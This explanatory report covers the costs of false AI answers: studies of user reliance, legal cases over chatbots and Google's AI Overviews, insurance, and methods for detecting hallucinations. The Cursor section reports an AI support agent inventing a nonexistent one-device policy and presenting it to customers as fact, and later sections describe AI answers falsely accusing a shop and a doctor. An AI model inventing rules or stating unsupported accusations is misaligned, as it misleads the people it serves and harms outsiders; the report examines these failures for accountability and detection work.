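The evidence is mixed on whether web search is safer than asking an AI assistant. In several experiments that Yazan and colleagues review, people did about equally well with chatbots and search engines, and chatbots took less effort. Across five experiments on false news, people who looked a story up online were 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. But in a medical experiment, people with access to an AI assistant checked less and answered less accurately than people without one.

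Professionals make mistakes too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, 17.3% of the experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots'. About 2.7% of the chatbots' answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 9.8% of the experts'. The scoring counted answers that left out key information as incorrect, which may have penalized experts who wrote briefly.

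*Human vs. artificial intelligence* found the opposite for questions about medication, where physicians outperformed ChatGPT with answers less than half as long. But the evaluators recognized nearly all the chatbot's answers as AI-written, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their scores. Neither study settles how a current assistant compares with a doctor, and many people who have a question at night can't reach a doctor.

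Even a mediocre assistant can help someone who would otherwise guess. In a pilot for the experiment with 308 people, participants without help got each question right less than half the time. With an AI answer and sources, people were right 73.4% of the time when the AI was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. If the AI were right on 90% of such questions, they would get about 69% right (0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8%). They would fall below 50% only if the AI were right less than 44% of the time.

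Too much distrust also harms users. Of 100 answers from that assistant, users would reject about 24 of the 90 right ones and accept about seven of the ten wrong ones. Making users more skeptical of every answer would therefore do more harm than good here, unless it helped them pick out the wrong ones.

Average error rates also don't show how easily a second opinion would correct a mistake. If one surgeon misinforms a patient, another might well give the right answer. But if an assistant keeps giving the same false answer, asking it again in a second session won't help, even if it is wrong less often than surgeons.

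## What do false answers cost businesses, and who is liable?

A false answer can cost three parties money besides the user who acts on it. The business that runs the assistant may have to pay refunds or damages, and it may lose customers. The model's developer may be sued over the model's output. A person or firm may lose work because an assistant described them falsely, even if they have never used it. Google both develops the model behind its AI Overviews and runs the product, while the electronics shop only runs an assistant on another company's model.

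### The invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025, the coding assistant Cursor began logging some users out whenever they switched computers. The cause was a fault in a change that its maker, the startup Anysphere, had made to improve session security. One user wrote to customer support and quickly received an email from "Sam", a bot that the user took for a person. According to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), Sam wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such rule existed.

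The user posted about it on Reddit, and the story spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Readers thought the email officially confirmed a new policy. Many of them worked on several machines, and some said they were canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", according to eWeek.

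Sam may have given the false answer to only a handful of customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* quotes a New York Times report that the bot told "several customers" about the rule. Marcus Merrell of the software-testing firm Sauce Labs pointed out that such bots vary their answers, so even a count of everyone who asked about the logouts wouldn't show how many were told about the rule. Nobody has published a figure for how many people read about it online, but two large forums must have reached far more than several people. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes a wave of cancellations without giving a number, and most of the people who canceled may never have written to Sam.

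Publicity can greatly increase the loss from a false answer. Suppose five customers get a false reply, 50,000 people read about it, and 0.5% of those readers cancel a $20 monthly subscription that they would have kept for another year. The company loses $60,000 (250 cancellations × $240). If only the five customers had known about the reply and all had canceled, the loss would have been $1,200.

Accounts of the refunds differ. eWeek reports that Cursor refunded "affected users", but Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) reports that Truell said "the user" got a refund, which suggests one person. Truell also announced that Cursor now labels AI responses in support emails, although AI still handles those emails first. The label addresses some users' complaint that a bot with a human name was deceptive, but it doesn't help a customer work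 out whether a rule in the email exists.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known early ruling on a company's chatbot. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people whose close relative has died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the fare difference. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot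 had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

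The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied the text, so that defense failed. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clearly worded term could have protected the airline.

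Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures, because two of its additions are each off by $10 to Moffatt's disadvantage.

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in this case may not have used a language model. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. But Rivers held that it makes no difference whether information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, so his reasoning applies at least as well to current assistants.

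A more senior court has since reached a similar result. According to *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a judgment by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, shows that businesses are responsible for what their AI chatbots tell customers. The article warns insurance brokers that this includes them. Other disputes end with a refund. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) reports that the Swiss phone company GoMo paid back 44 francs for a wrong bill caused by its chatbot, but only after weeks of argument.

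Customers seek compensation from the business they dealt with, which may not have built the model. Whether the business can recover what it pays them from the developer depends on their contract and on what went wrong. If an employee of the electronics shop typed an old return period into the system instructions, the developer has done nothing wrong. If the falsehood comes from the model's weights, the shop has a better case against the developer, which may hear the same complaint from many other businesses that use the model.

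### One promise, 2,000 customers

The sums in these disputes are small because each involved one customer. But if the shop's assistant promises a $50 refund that the shop doesn't offer, and 2,000 customers rely on that promise, honoring it would cost the shop $100,000.

Much of the cost depends on how quickly the shop corrects the error. If 100 customers a day rely on the promise, each day of delay costs $5,000, so the shop owes $10,000 if it finds the error after two days and $100,000 if it takes 20. The shop can compare that daily cost with the price of checking its assistant's answers more often.

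The shop's legal exposure may be lower than $100,000. Under the test in Moffatt, each customer would have to show that they relied on the promise, which would be hard for someone who bought the headphones before reading it. Many customers also won't pursue a $50 claim, and if one in ten does, the shop pays $10,000.

Refusing to pay could still be a mistake. If those 200 customers each win $50 and recover a $125 fee like the one in Moffatt, the shop owes $35,000, more than three times what the refunds would have cost. Losing the first case could also encourage the other 1,800 customers to claim.

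### False statements about outsiders

A business can look up its own refund rules, but people and companies outside it often don't know when an assistant describes them falsely, because the answers appear on other people's screens. German courts have decided several such cases about Google's AI answers since 2025.

The most detailed judgment comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about the AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop plus the German word for "scam". Google's search box suggested adding that word, so many people could easily have sent the same query.

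On January 20, 2026, an overview said the shop was known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. Six days later, another overview made similar accusations in different words. Both cited a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. Their lawyer complained to Google on February 2, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar text. Because the error recurred with different wording, anyone searching for the exact text of the first overview would have missed the later ones.

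German courts had previously protected search engines. Under rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, a search engine normally had to act only after it learned of an obvious violation on a page it linked to. The Munich court declined to apply this rule to AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out its reasons:

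- The overviews answered in their own words and with their own structure, and even advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.
- They contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue over those accusations, since the linked websites had never made them.

The court also found that Google could have compared the overviews with the pages behind them, which amounts to a grounding check. It did not decide whether this duty begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. But it held that the duty isn't limited to obvious violations.

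Some of the accusations were opinions, which German law protects strongly, but the court gave these less protection because they rested on false facts and came from an algorithm instead of a person's conviction. The publishers didn't win everything. For example, the court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collector, because that claim wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true.

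The court ordered Google not to repeat the other accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages, and this kind of order doesn't require the claimant to show that Google was at fault. Google pointed out that the overviews no longer appeared, but the court replied that Google's algorithms might produce them again. That worry is sensible, because even ten correct answers don't show that the false one has gone. Security Management reported that Google plans to appeal, and Google's spokesperson stressed that the decision was "not yet final".

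Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favor. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI texts that pointed users to cheaper imitations of its scents. The court found that users see such texts as search information, not as Google's own advertising, so Google had not used the company's trademarks.

Lawyers disagree about how far the two decisions conflict. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, says the courts took markedly different views of what a search engine does, and prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always organized information automatically, and that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could lead providers to block too much. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, considers the decisions compatible. SKW Schwarz has the better argument, because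 the Berlin texts stayed close to the linked search results, while the Munich overviews added accusations that the sources didn't contain. The Berlin court was also deciding a question of trademark law, not whether Google is liable for a false statement.

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful. According to PPC Land, the claimant lost because the overview was not false.

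In October 2026, a court in Aachen issued an injunction over AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer answers. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), AI Mode answers to searches for a doctor's name stated that he had a criminal conviction and had been through several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor found out only because a colleague told him. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and similar texts later appeared for other search terms.

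The Aachen court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, or "interferer". German law uses this term both for someone who makes an unlawful statement and for someone who helps to spread it, so the term alone doesn't show whether the Aachen court, like the Munich court, treated the answer as Google's own statement.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of mistake entity conflation, in which an AI attributes true facts about one person or company to another. A careless grounding check can miss it. When an answer says someone was convicted of a crime, for example, the software must check both that the source reports a conviction and that the conviction is that person's.

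### American defamation claims

American law makes such claims harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false answer that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the accusation.

The court gave several independent reasons. A reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact in the circumstances, which included ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was even negligent, and as a public figure he needed to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. He also had suffered no measurable loss.

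Walters involved one reader, who didn't believe what he read, so it is weak guidance for a falsehood that reaches thousands of people. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that, it says, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It alleges that customers canceled contracts as a result. If it can prove that, it will have shown that readers believed the claim and that it lost money, both of which were missing in Walters.

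Recurrence can also affect whether a developer is at fault. A developer can plausibly argue that it didn't know about a false statement its model made once. That argument is much weaker if the person described in the statement has complained, with evidence, and the model keeps repeating it.

### Does it help to tell users to check?

Businesses often defend themselves by arguing that users knew they should check the answer. This defense failed for Air Canada even though the correct rule was one click away. Google made a broader argument in Munich, that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links to see whether the sources agree.

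The Munich court accepted that users could check the overview, but held that this doesn't normally free anyone from responsibility for a false statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete and false claim, even if the article inside gives the correct facts, because some people read only the headline. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves. After the ruling, Google again argued that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

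A more visible warning might have helped Google a little. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the court relied partly on the fact that the overview carried no visible sign that it might be unreliable. But a warning wouldn't have changed the court's other findings, including that the accusations were Google's own and that its sources didn't support them.

The Georgia court gave weight to warnings, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the only reader in Walters had seen the warnings and checked the answer. Most people aren't that careful, and the trial with medical students suggests that a general warning changes little. If a disclaimer persuaded 10% of the shop's 2,000 customers to look up the refund rule, the other 1,800 would still rely on the false promise, at a cost of $90,000.

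A disclaimer is also more reasonable for some assistants than for others. ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything, and OpenAI can't know every fact about every radio host. But a shop sets its own refund policy, so it can check its assistant's answers against that policy. It is hard to justify telling customers to verify what a shop says about its own rules, and Rivers saw no reason why they should have to.

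### Insurance

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers among those "sending businesses the bill" for invented answers. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One excludes a category of claims that includes defamation. A business whose insurer adds that clause would itself have to pay for a case like the Munich publishers'.

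Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. In 2025, the startup Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover may not suit recurring errors. If the shop's assistant is right 99% of the time, as expected, its average performance would not justify a payout, even if the remaining 1% includes the $50 promise to 2,000 customers.

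Even a policy that covers false promises could pay nothing. Suppose the shop must bear the first $5,000 of each claim. If the policy treats the 2,000 refunds of $50 as separate claims, the insurer owes nothing. If it treats them as a single claim because they have the same cause, the insurer owes $95,000. A business worried about recurring errors should therefore check how its policy groups related claims.

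Insurers have their own reason to be cautious, because shops that use the same model can all suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 300 shops, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 loss like this one. If the errors are independent, about six shops claim in a typical year, and the insurer pays around $600,000. If all 300 shops use the same model and the errors come from its weights, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $30 million at once. The average cost per year is the same, but an insurer that had set aside money for six claims couldn't pay 300.

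## How can a false answer be detected as it is written?

Suppose the electronics shop's assistant has just written "You can return them within 30 days", and the customer hasn't seen it yet. Software can still block the sentence or add a warning, but only if a detector can detect the error without already having the right answer. Detectors look for evidence in the model's uncertainty, in its internal activations, in the documents the assistant received, or on the web.

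| Detector | What it examines | Extra work for each answer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | How likely each token was | Almost none | Errors with high probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Whether repeated answers agree in meaning | Several more answers | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Probe | Activations inside the model | Almost none after training | False links between real people, places and dates |
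| Document check | The answer beside the supplied text | A tenth of a second to several seconds | Errors in the documents |
| Web check | Each claim beside search results | Many searches and model calls | Errors that web pages repeat |

A detector's delay matters because many assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it. Word probabilities and probes can score each token as it appears. The other detectors need at least a finished sentence, so the operator must either hold the text back or risk having to retract something the customer has already read.

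### Word probabilities

The software that draws each token already has its probability, so a detector can use it with almost no extra computation. A common measure is surprise, −ln *p*, which is high for unlikely tokens. When the assistant writes "30", which had a probability of 35%, the surprise is 1.05. A token with a probability of 99% has a surprise of 0.01.

But a token can be unlikely because there are many ways to say the same thing. In the correct answer "You have two weeks", the word "two" might have a probability of just 3%, and so a surprise of 3.5. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested detectors on 18,785 labeled items, such as names and dates, from biographies that ChatGPT wrote. Detectors that used only the probabilities of individual tokens flagged too many of them.

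The pattern of token probabilities over a whole answer is more informative. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) records the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely candidates for each token and feeds the sequence to a neural network with 5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. The network reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for answer length alone. Detectors that reduced the probabilities to summary statistics did much worse. However, the network reads the sequence forward and backward, so it cannot run until the answer is finished. Each language model also needs its own trained version of the network.

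### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of different wordings by comparing meanings. Software draws several answers to the same question, and another model tests whether they imply each other. Answers that do go into one group, so "14 days" and "two weeks" count as the same answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

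semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of seven, two and one, their semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Generating ten extra answers takes about 11 times the computation. The operator can run them in parallel to limit the delay, but still has to pay for them. The method works best for short answers. Two long biographies may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth, so the software must split them into smaller pieces before comparing them.

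The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers, such as the three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model is writing something false. The model doesn't have to generate extra answers for the probe to work, but someone must first train the probe on text with the errors marked.

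Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the marking of hallucinated entities in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, a now outdated model, then picked out these entities and searched the web for evidence of each one. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little support.

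Their simplest probe gives token *i* a probability of

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **h**ᵢ is the list of activations for that token, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training determines *b* and the weights **w**, one for each activation. If the weighted sum plus *b* is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 2, the probability is 88%. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

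The simple probe leaves the model unchanged. A second version adds adapters, small trainable parts inside the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but also change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a penalty during training that keeps its output close to the original.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, the version with adapters 0.90 and semantic entropy 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true entities, the simple probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones, the version with adapters 72% and semantic entropy 39%. The probes did about as well on medical questions that weren't in their training data, while semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.60.

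Even so, an answer with 30 correct names and dates would get about three false flags at that threshold. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token scored too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations meaningfully. They consider the probes too unreliable for deployment.

The labels are another weak point. To audit them, the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of these but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If 300 of 1,000 entities were false, the same rates would produce about 242 correct flags and 111 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the "hallucinated" labels would be mistakes. In a separate check of 50 entities, a person agreed with Claude on 84%. A probe trained on such labels learns some of Claude's mistakes, and a test with similar labels may count those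 mistakes as correct.

Entity probes are also poorly suited to detecting false links between real things. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Paris" names a real person and a real city, but she was born in Warsaw. The probes sometimes flag longer phrases like this, although they weren't designed to.

The shop rents its model from a company that probably doesn't let customers see the model's activations. The shop could instead run the finished answer through an open model and apply a probe there. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another model's text, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. But this takes extra computing time and may delay the answer.

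Other probes use attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) measures how much attention each token gets from later ones and gives the largest values to a simple classifier. The classifier beat other attention-based detectors in most tests, but the tests used only models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters.

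### Checks against supplied documents

A shop's assistant has an advantage over a general chatbot because the shop can check an answer against its own policy. HaluGate, a detector from the open-source project vLLM, does this in three stages.

The detector first decides whether the user's request needs a fact check. A request for a poem doesn't, and checking the poem could produce absurd warnings about unsupported claims. This stage takes about 12 milliseconds and was right on 96.4% of vLLM's test questions.

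If documents or tool results are available, a second model compares the answer with them and marks each token as supported or unsupported. In vLLM's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates, 1887 to 1889, and its height, 330 meters. The assistant writes 1950 and 500 meters, and the second model marks both numbers as unsupported.

A third model then checks whether the source supports each flagged phrase, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. HaluGate drops the flag if the source supports the phrase, and treats a contradiction as more serious than missing support. The operator can block the answer, show a warning or just record the problem.

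vLLM gives a total delay of 76 to 162 milliseconds on ordinary processors, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for asking GPT-4 to judge. But the second stage alone takes about 365 milliseconds when the source is around 16,000 tokens long, so a shop with a long manual should expect a longer wait.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. Used alone, the second stage misses nearly half of the unsupported passages, and a third of its flags are wrong. The third stage can remove wrong flags, but it can't catch errors that the second stage missed, because it checks only flagged phrases. vLLM's description gives no accuracy figure for the stages combined.

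*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar service that Microsoft built into products. Before designing it, the researchers examined errors in real summaries. Of the errors that could be detected by checking against a source, only 5% involved a new name or other entity, so software that only looks for unfamiliar names would miss most of them.

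The service combines three small models. One looks for names that are missing from the source, another tests whether the source supports each statement, and a third marks suspect words. Decision trees turn their results into a single score. On Microsoft's own test set, the model that marks words caught 66.8% of the bad summaries, and 61% of its flags were right. GPT-4 did about equally well but took 7.9 seconds instead of 1.3.

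Over a month of live traffic, the service blocked 3.2% of outputs when it could only detect errors. When GPT-4 could also rewrite flagged text, the blocked share fell to 0.58%. The usual delay stayed at around a second, but the slowest 2% of answers took about 7 seconds or more because they needed rewriting.

The fall to 0.58% means that users lost fewer answers, but 1% or more of the answers could still have been false. The figure leaves out every error that the detector missed, and a rewritten answer can pass the detector and still be wrong. In a separate test with 630 summary points, the service flagged 25, and a person confirmed 15 of them. Rewriting fixed 10 of those 15.

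The result also depends on who judges the flags. On live traffic, GPT-4 judged more than 80% of the flags correct, whereas the person judged 60% correct. The two samples differ, but GPT-4 had also labeled much of the training data, so the detector had partly learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments. The system is old by now. Its conference paper dates from April 2025 and the first version from July 2024.

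Even a modern model can miss an unsupported statement when checking a text against its source if the statement happens to be true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found that these were the most common errors that models missed. The detector caught 88.1% of false versions of such statements, which suggests that it relied partly on what it had learned in training, not only on the source.

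If a shop's policy doesn't mention receipts and its assistant tells customers that they need a receipt, a grader may accept the claim because many shops have such a rule. The grader might make this mistake for every customer who asks. Checking answers against the policy document also won't catch an answer that accurately repeats an outdated policy.

### Checks against the web

The shop's documents don't cover whether passengers can pack a power bank in a checked suitcase, but a search can find the air-safety rules. SAFE and FActScore, two systems that Obeso and colleagues describe, check an answer against outside sources. They split the answer into claims that a grader can judge separately, look for evidence on each claim, and decide whether the evidence supports it.

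Each judgment comes with evidence that the operator can inspect. But the check is slow and expensive, and few people would wait for it to finish before seeing a reply about luggage. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence may produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. An answer with 20 claims, each taking two searches and three model calls, would require 40 searches and 60 calls.

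Each step can go wrong. If the software separates the claim "it runs from delivery" from the sentence about the return period, the claim becomes meaningless. A search may find nothing on a true but obscure claim, or may find a page like the WKNA49 article that misled DuckDuckGo. The grader can also misread good evidence. In the audit by Obeso and colleagues, Claude missed about one planted error in five even with web search.

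### How well do newer models find errors?

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. They took passages from Wikipedia and factual question sets and had language models change details in some, such as replacing Tizen with webOS as the operating system of Samsung televisions. The tested models labelled each passage as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain, and got one point for a correct verdict and half a point for "uncertain".

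| Model (English passages) | Score | Right | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 38% | 56% | 7% |

The last three columns, calculated from the published scores and the rates of "uncertain", show differences that a single score can hide. Gemini 3 Flash was right slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but wrong more than twice as often. GPT-5 mini was rarely wrong, mainly because it declined to judge more than half of the passages.

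Finding the exact error was harder. On a combined measure of precision and recall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% at locating the false words and GPT-5.4 scored 43%. When they located an error, Gemini corrected it 86% of the time and GPT-5.4 64%. A service that automatically rewrites answers has to detect, locate and correct errors, so its success rate will be lower than its detection rate suggests.

The models were more cautious about invented people and things. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of them, and the scores imply that it labeled the rest "hallucinated". GPT-5.4 did nearly the same. This part of the test contained only invented entities, so it doesn't show how often the models would doubt a real but obscure person.

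Agents were harder to check because the error might lie in a plan, a tool call or the reading of a result. The best score was 72.4% on English records of agents' work and 64.6% on Chinese ones. Since half the records contained errors, a model could score about 50% by guessing.

Qiu and colleagues also tested ways to improve detection, using the smaller Qwen3 models. Letting the models reason before answering helped, and web search generally helped more. Further training on 5,000 pairs of true and false examples raised scores on HaluCheck, but the trained models got worse on other tests of English text and agents. They may have learned to recognize what these particular errors looked like.

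Planted errors make scoring easy, but they may differ from the errors models make. If researchers change a fact that a model learned correctly, the model can detect the error because it conflicts with its training. A natural error often comes from something the model learned wrongly, so there may be no such conflict. Models that did better on HaluCheck also tended to do better at detecting natural errors. This supports HaluCheck's ranking of models, but it doesn't show that a model would detect the same share of errors in an assistant's real answers.

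### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues also tested how well detectors catch self-consistent errors, which were no rarer in larger models. For this test, they used four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia. They built separate test sets for self-consistent and other errors, with the same number of wrong answers in each.

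| Detector | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
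| The same, plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Of the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting ordinary errors, but it was usually worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, if all the samples have the same meaning. The samples for some correct answers do vary in meaning, so the detector ranks those answers as more suspect than the errors. If 20% of the correct answers had an entropy above 0 and the rest tied with the errors, the AUROC would be 0.40, counting each tie as half.

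The AUROC of probes also fell, by 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the model and training data. This drop is more informative because probes don't measure agreement between samples. Using the activations, the probes still separated many self-consistent errors from correct answers, but less clearly than they separated other errors.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) checked whether such differences are just a product of the definitions. They drew three answers per question from each of four models, and called an error "Ghost" if most of the three answers agreed and "Flickering" if they didn't. In one Ghost error, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although he plays football.

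When disagreement between the answers was used to detect errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghost errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors. The researchers note that this comparison is partly circular, because agreement both defines the groups and provides the score. They therefore kept the groups but scored the full responses by how much their words or overall meaning varied. The AUROC gap between the groups shrank to 0.08–0.29 but remained in every test.

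Those scores still depend on sampling several answers. LLaDA, one of the four models, is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could train a detector on how a single answer took shape. The detector was still worse at catching repeated errors than other errors, but it caught them better than disagreement between samples had. LLaDA's confidence was useless for this, averaging 0.951 for right answers to trivia questions and 0.950 for wrong ones.

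Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt instead of drawing repeated answers to one prompt. They found that current detectors mostly detect consistency rather than correctness. Models got similar scores on a medical test and on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but the medical errors often changed with the prompt while the TruthfulQA errors mostly stayed the same. An operator therefore can't rely on rewording a question to expose misconceptions.

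### A second model, or a different signal

Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model. It doesn't answer the question itself. Instead, it reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on its activations produces another score. The two scores then combine as

final score = (1 − *λ*) × first model's score + *λ* × second model's score

The researchers chose *λ* on separate validation data. Adding the second score raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, by 0.01 to 0.10, but errors are still harder to catch when the first model repeats them.

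Tan and colleagues' explanation is that different models rarely share these errors, but their comparison of second models suggests that size matters too. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. Adding a 72-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family raised it to 0.869, and the best *λ* was 1, so the first model's score contributed nothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from a larger model's better knowledge, which helps less when the first model is already one of the best available.

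Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for a different signal in a single model. Their detector computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the model's weights that would make its answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. The suspicion score is

‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′))

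where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients before and after the noise, ‖*g*‖ is the size of the first, and cos measures how similar their directions are. The idea is that a fact the model learned from many contexts withstands the noise, while a falsehood it memorized from sparse or noisy text doesn't.

On questions where two older Llama models gave highly consistent answers, this method had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It needs full access to the model and more computing than ordinary use, and it may flag rare facts because a model memorizes those too. It could also miss a popular misconception, which might withstand the noise as well as a fact does if it appears in thousands of texts.

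### Why the widest errors can look safest

The link between consistency and reach is easiest to see with a question that has only two likely answers, one right and one wrong. Suppose 10,000 people ask it, and the model samples a new answer for each. With enough samples, semantic entropy depends only on how evenly the answers split:

| Users who get the false answer | False answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
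|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.20 |
| 35% | 3,500 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 0.20 |
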